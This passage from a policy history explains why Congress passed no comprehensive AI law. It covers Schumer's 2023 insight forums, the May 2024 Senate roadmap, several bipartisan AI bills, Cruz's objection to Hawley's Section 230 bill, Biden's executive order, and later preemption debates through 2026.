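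Okezue Bell, president of the technology advocacy group Fidutam, thought that dealing with current problems such as discrimination and disinformation would help prevent larger ones later. Russell replied to the skeptics in general that they could dismiss the risk if they knew how to control such a system, and nobody at the forum claimed to know. His reply does not answer the panelists who, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, doubted that AGI would exist soon, because they could accept that the problem was unsolved and still think there was time to solve it.

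At the end, Schumer listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree. As *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) gives them, they were:

1. AI has great potential but also poses immediate and long-term risks.
2. Competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, if leading developers took a "more modular and open approach."
3. Government must create and enforce guardrails so that unscrupulous companies do not start a race to the bottom.
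4. Research on alignment is key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help it happen quickly.

Not everyone is likely to have agreed on the second point, since Russell and Yoshua Bengio were both in the room and had told the Judiciary Committee in July that publishing powerful models was dangerous. According to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's own summary, participants "varied substantially" in their level of concern and agreed mainly on the need for more research, including standard ways to assess risk.

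### The argument over closed doors

Hawley stayed away from the first forum and called it a "giant cocktail party for big tech." Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, attended but objected that senators had to "sit there and ask no questions." She called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute estimated the combined net worth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, observed that the executives' advice tended to suit their companies. Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI two months after Meta had released its Llama 2 model for free.

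The forums had defenders too. Raji thought the organizers had taken care to make the first one "as balanced as it could be," and the later ones had fewer celebrities. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Capps told Lazzaro that the senators at his forum asked strong questions and that, without cameras, nobody tried to create a partisan moment for television. His account suggests that Warren's complaint about questions applied mainly to the first forum.

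These are good replies to the charges that the forums were unbalanced or a waste of time, but they do less to justify the secrecy. Privacy is most useful when people bargaining over a text need to make concessions that would embarrass them in public, and the forums had no text. Secrecy also made it harder for the public to trace who had influenced the senators, whereas Blumenthal could match his proposals to sworn testimony.

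### The roadmap of May 2024

When the forums ended on 6 December, Schumer said that work continued on "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation" (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, 2023). Rounds told reporters that the committees should now take over and choose the subjects they cared about (Miller). By May 2024 Schumer had given up waiting for what he called "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). On 15 May the working group published the roadmap, a 31-page report with recommendations for the committees but no draft bill.

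The roadmap is most definite about money, recommending that Congress raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with emergency appropriations to fill the gap. It also supports additional money for defense. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, described the sum as covering three years, but the roadmap gives it as an annual level. The figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, which had proposed $8 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. According to the working group, everyone at the second forum had endorsed at least those amounts. This endorsement carries less weight than it might seem to, because the speakers included many investors, executives and academics whose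 fields would benefit.

The roadmap encourages companies to test their most capable models and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards." This is a request, and the industry might write the standards itself. The roadmap also asks committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, which could cover the small but dangerous model that Brad Smith had described in September. Such rules would need reliable tests, and the senators accepted that these might not exist yet. In that case, they suggested using indirect measures for the time being.

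The working group also left committees to decide when the law should require an evaluation before release. Schumer had proposed a requirement of this kind thirteen months earlier, in April 2023, and it was his only firm rule. The roadmap's section on AI risks mentions neither licenses nor a new regulator. The working group asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and then develop a policy. It had put much the same questions to 17 experts in December, and they had not agreed on an answer.

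The roadmap's passage on liability asks committees to consider "whether there is a need for additional standards" for developers, the businesses that deploy AI, and users. It does not mention Section 230 or the principle that Jain said most speakers supported. The roadmap does not adopt Rudin's rule either, and only asks committees to explore "if and when" they might need to require explanations. It is firmer on some other subjects, supporting a comprehensive data privacy law and asking committees to write legislation on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

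Tech Policy Press found civil society groups' reactions to the roadmap "almost uniformly negative," with some exceptions, while industry praised it. Fortune (2024) reported that Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said he felt "betrayed" after taking part in good faith. On 20 May the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report," which Axios (2024) quoted as arguing that a process starting with "industry in the driver's seat" was bound to fail the public.

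The roadmap gives a dollar figure for spending but mostly open questions for regulation, which fits the criticism of industry influence but does not prove that the executives caused this. Young had said in September that he joined the effort partly to keep Congress from acting "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require," and because the roadmap needed his and Rounds's approval, it would probably have been cautious anyway. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group whose president had spoken at the sixth forum, called the roadmap "an important document" and valued the education senators had received, but worried that the text neglected the public interest.

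According to Lawfare, Schumer answered that he had only ever meant the roadmap to inform the committees, not to produce legislation itself. That is consistent with his June 2023 plan, but after nine forums the committees had a list of subjects much like the one he had announced then. He hoped the committees would produce bipartisan bills that could pass by the end of 2024, with an election due in November.

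## Getting a bill to a vote: the other proposals and why no major law passed

The forums and the licensing framework drew the most attention in 2023, but other members of Congress had already written bills. A catalog from the New England Council (2023), a business group, included bills on political advertising and on a new commission for digital platforms. The seven bills below show the range of proposals.

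| Bill | What it would have done | Lead sponsors | Introduced | How far it got by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Removed online services' legal shield in cases involving generative AI | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 14 June 2023 | Stayed in committee after an objection on the floor |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Banned materially deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates | Klobuchar (D), Hawley (R) | 12 September 2023 | Left committee in May 2024, no recorded floor vote |
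| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Required labels on AI content, and testing or reports for risky uses | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | 15 November 2023 | Left committee in December 2024, no floor vote |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | Barred spending on any AI system that could launch a nuclear weapon without human control | Markey (D), Lieu (D) | April and May 2023 | Stayed in committee |
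| CREATE AI Act | Given researchers access to computing power and data | Heinrich (D), Eshoo (D) | July 2023 | Committees in both chambers approved it, no floor vote |
| National AI Commission Act | Set up a 20-member commission to recommend rules | Lieu (D), Buck (R), Eshoo (D) | 20 June 2023 | Stayed in committee |
| AI Advancement Act | Ordered security tests and studies of AI in the military and finance | Heinrich (D), Rounds (R) | October 2023 | Stayed in committee, but parts passed in the defense act |

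Most of these bills covered one subject and had support from both parties, so Schumer's wish for a comprehensive law cannot be the only reason they failed.

The bill from John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, came closest to a general law on AI. Thune described it in a speech in the Congressional Record for 28 November 2023. It would have required large internet platforms to tell users when generative AI had created content. Companies using AI for significant decisions in the most sensitive areas, such as running critical infrastructure, would have had to certify that they had met testing standards. Companies using AI in a second group of "high-impact" areas would only have had to publish reports. Companies would mostly have certified their own compliance, without the licensing regulator that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted.

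Thune hoped the Commerce Committee would take up the bill "in the coming months." The committee approved it on 31 July 2024, but its chair, Maria Cantwell, did not formally report it to the Senate until 18 December, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. That left 16 days before the Congress ended and the bill expired.

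### What passed in the defense act

Congress did enact some AI provisions in 2023, through the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate adopted the final text on 13 December by 87 votes to 13. According to that day's Congressional Record, Schumer told colleagues it would give the Pentagon more resources to "deploy and develop AI." The act directed the Pentagon to pay outside hackers for finding flaws in AI models and to study the vulnerabilities of military AI, both ideas from the AI Advancement Act. It also created a prize competition for technology that detects and watermarks AI-generated content.

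These provisions were easy to accept because they concern the military's own work and put no duties on companies that sell AI to the public. They were also part of a bill that Congress was certain to pass, as it had every year for more than 60 years.

The defense act could carry disputed measures too. In 2023 congressional leaders added a short extension of a surveillance program, although neither chamber had included one in its bill. Senators who objected forced a vote, but 65 senators voted to keep the extension. Leaders could have tried the same with an AI law, but they had no agreed text to add. Even an agreed text might not have survived negotiations with the House. On the day of the Senate vote, Schumer and Rounds complained that the House had refused their proposal for a board to review government records on unidentified flying objects.

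The nuclear launch proposal also made some progress this way. In December 2024 the next defense act declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was weaker than the ban on spending that Ed Markey and Ted Lieu had proposed, but their bill and the AI Advancement Act were the only narrow AI bills in the table whose main ideas became law in that Congress.

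### How one senator stopped the Section 230 bill

On 13 December 2023, a few hours before the Senate passed the defense act, Hawley tried a faster way to pass his bill with Blumenthal, the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2023). The bill had been with the Commerce Committee since June. It would have removed Section 230's protection in lawsuits and prosecutions involving "the use or provision of generative AI," according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

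The bill's wording is broad. If a search engine's AI summary repeated a false accusation that a user had posted on a website, the search engine could no longer rely on Section 230, because generative AI had produced the summary. NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, warned that the bill could endanger autocorrect, recommendations and search engines, and argued that it failed to define generative AI properly.

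Opponents expected Hawley's move. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, a hostile account from a technology blog, describes rumors of earlier attempts to pass the bill without debate. On 11 December a coalition wrote to Schumer and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, arguing that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reports that the signers ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the American Civil Liberties Union.

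On the Senate floor, Hawley described a chatbot that had encouraged a man to kill himself, and argued that parents should be able to take AI companies to court as they could any other company (Congressional Record, 2023). He called his proposal "a simple bill" with no regulation in it. He then asked for unanimous consent to take the bill away from the Commerce Committee and treat it as passed, with no amendments or recorded vote.

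When the presiding officer asked if anyone objected, Ted Cruz of Texas, the top Republican on the Commerce Committee, did so, which ended the attempt. Cruz said that he shared Hawley's anger at large technology companies, but that his committee had not debated the bill, amended it or heard testimony on its effects. He also feared that broad liability would harm an industry in which American start-ups had attracted $38 billion that year, by his figures more than 14 times as much as their Chinese competitors.

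Hawley then reminded Cruz that he had once favored letting people sue technology companies over writing detailed rules for them. Cruz answered that he still liked liability as a tool but wanted it "focused and targeted," and did not want to set trial lawyers on every AI company. The two Republicans disagreed on policy here, though both wanted to weaken Section 230.

Cruz's procedural complaint was fair, but the committee system also hurt the bill. Hawley and Blumenthal had questioned AI companies about liability in the Judiciary Committee, and Hawley said that every company witness he asked had agreed that Section 230 did not cover AI. That questioning did not count as consideration by the Commerce Committee, which had jurisdiction over the bill. The witnesses' answers also weaken Hawley's case for urgency. If they were right, courts could already hear many claims over what chatbots wrote,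 and the bill would mainly have affected services that mix AI with material from users.

Techdirt had heard that no Democrat wanted to object. This is hearsay, but if true, the bill may have had much more support than its failure suggests. A request for unanimous consent doesn't measure support, because a single senator can block it. On the same day, single senators also blocked a gun safety bill, a resolution on vaccines for the Senate's teenage pages, and a vote on two nominees for US attorney.

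### A shortage of time

Eight House Republicans joined the Democrats to remove Speaker Kevin McCarthy on 3 October 2023, and the House could not pass legislation until it elected Mike Johnson on 25 October. Congress also had to prevent government shutdowns at the end of September and in mid-November. These events slowed other work, but they do not explain why the Senate's AI bills failed, because the Senate had not sent the House a major AI bill.

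Competition for the Senate's time explains more. Schumer told the Senate on 13 December that he had three major goals for the month: confirming military officers whose promotions one senator had held up, passing the defense act, and agreeing on aid for Ukraine and other allies. AI legislation was not among them, though he had held the last two forums a week earlier.

The 118th Congress also passed few laws on any subject. It had been sitting for almost a year when the defense act became only its 31st law. By the end it had enacted 274, compared with 362 in the previous Congress. Bills on AI therefore faced worse odds than usual, but Congress could still act quickly on technology when its leaders wanted to. In April 2024, seven weeks after members introduced the original proposal, it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. House leaders had attached the measure to a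 foreign aid package.

Schumer held the forums before drafting anything, which took several more months. The Rules Committee approved the elections bill on 15 May 2024, the same day the working group published its roadmap, and the Commerce Committee acted on Thune's bill in July. No one can know whether the committees would have moved sooner without the forums. They did not have to wait, and *Congress Ramps Up Its Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the law firm Wiley, noted that a House committee had held three AI hearings by late 2023. But Schumer had told chairs that proposals would follow the forums, and a chair had little reason to work on a bill that a larger one might soon replace.

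The elections bill cleared committee early enough, but that was not sufficient. In June, the League of Women Voters (2024) and more than 50 partner organizations asked for a quick floor vote on that bill and two related ones. The Congressional Record shows that Schumer announced later that summer that Klobuchar would ask for unanimous consent on two AI election bills. A Republican objected. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* lists no action on the bill after May.

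Schumer could have scheduled a normal vote, but he used the floor time for judges and other business. His choice was understandable, since confirming a judge takes only a simple majority, not 60 votes, and he could be fairly sure of success. But it suggests that AI legislation was less important to him than his speeches implied.

### Disagreement and lobbying

Disagreement about policy is a good explanation for why the bills that would have restricted companies or speech did not pass. Cruz opposed broad liability. The elections bill would have regulated what people could publish about candidates, and CSIS had warned in 2023 that rules on content would split the parties. Witnesses, companies and senators disagreed about licensing. Schumer's forums had not produced a compromise on any of these subjects.

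Policy disagreement is a less convincing explanation for why the other bills stalled. Few people publicly argued for letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but the Pentagon already had a policy of keeping humans involved, so legislation did not seem urgent. Lieu's commission would have studied many of the questions Schumer was already asking in the forums. The CREATE AI Act would have directed two agencies to set up a national research resource, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker*. An official task force had estimated the resource's cost at $2.6 billion over six years. These bills had few public opponents, but no leader made them a priority.

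OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted more than 450 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022. The count doesn't measure their influence, and many of them wanted research money or new protections rather than less regulation. The Section 230 bill shows how hard that influence is to judge. Cruz objected to the bill two days after the coalition's letter and shared its concern about innovation, but he also wanted to penalize platforms for removing speech, which many of the signers would have opposed. Nothing in his remarks shows that the letter changed his mind.

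Senate procedure gives lobbyists who oppose a bill an advantage, even if both sides are equally persuasive. The groups against Hawley's request needed one senator to object, while the groups supporting the elections bill needed either every senator's consent, or 60 votes and several days of the majority leader's time.

The shortage of floor time and the power of individual senators together best explain why both narrow and broad bills failed. A bill could pass if nobody objected, if leaders gave it floor time, or if they attached it to legislation Congress had to pass. Some AI bills had opponents, those without opponents lacked a leader willing to push them, and the comprehensive law never had a text.

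### The White House as a substitute

President Biden acted without waiting for Congress. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary promises to the White House to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises set no penalties for companies that broke them.

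Biden's executive order of 30 October went further by using the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government when they trained the most powerful models, initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. It did not require a license or set a standard that a model had to pass.

The order gave Democrats who wanted quick action some of what they had asked for, which may have reduced the pressure on them to accept a weak compromise, though there is little direct evidence of this. Thune used the order to argue for legislation, calling it overly broad and saying a new administration could easily reverse it, which would leave companies uncertain. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order could not replace the bills on liability and election deepfakes, because a president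 cannot create a new right to sue or outlaw deceptive political ads.

### The case for restraint

Some people thought Congress was right not to act. Thune credited "light-touch" rules with the growth of the American internet industry and wanted the same approach for AI. *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, by an R Street Institute fellow, warned that Hawley's bill could stop the next digital revolution "before it starts." NetChoice quoted Cruz as telling a conference that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI regulation.

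This argument has some merit. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework cited GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a license, and by 2026 developers had far surpassed it. A law that set the threshold there would have covered a huge number of ordinary products unless Congress or the regulator kept updating it. Cruz's objection also stopped a bill with a disputed definition from passing without amendments.

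The investment figures are weaker evidence, because they show that the United States was ahead of China but not that a testing requirement would have ended its lead. Thune's comparison with the internet is also weak, since many senators thought Congress had made a mistake by not regulating social media and were trying not to repeat it. Restraint is a poor defense of the failure to pass a major law, because Congress did not pass Thune's own light-touch bill either.

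### What later Congresses did

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows what kind of AI bill could succeed. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the bill, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House let it expire. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The subject was narrow, nobody in the Senate objected, and the bill had gone through committee. The elections bill was also narrow, but it remained controversial. Its sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025, and The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* records no further progress.

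By then the main dispute had shifted to preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. States had begun to pass their own AI rules, and House Republicans included a ten-year ban on enforcing them in the 2025 budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Later proposals therefore offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would require audits of leading AI companies twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House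 Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block a release is closer to the licensing plan of 2023 than to the evaluation program that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025. Members had introduced dozens of other AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

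Thune, who sponsored one of the 2023 bills, has been majority leader since January 2025 and so has had the power to propose what the Senate takes up. Congress has still not passed a general AI law. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and will take over in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate and, barring a veto override, Trump's signature.
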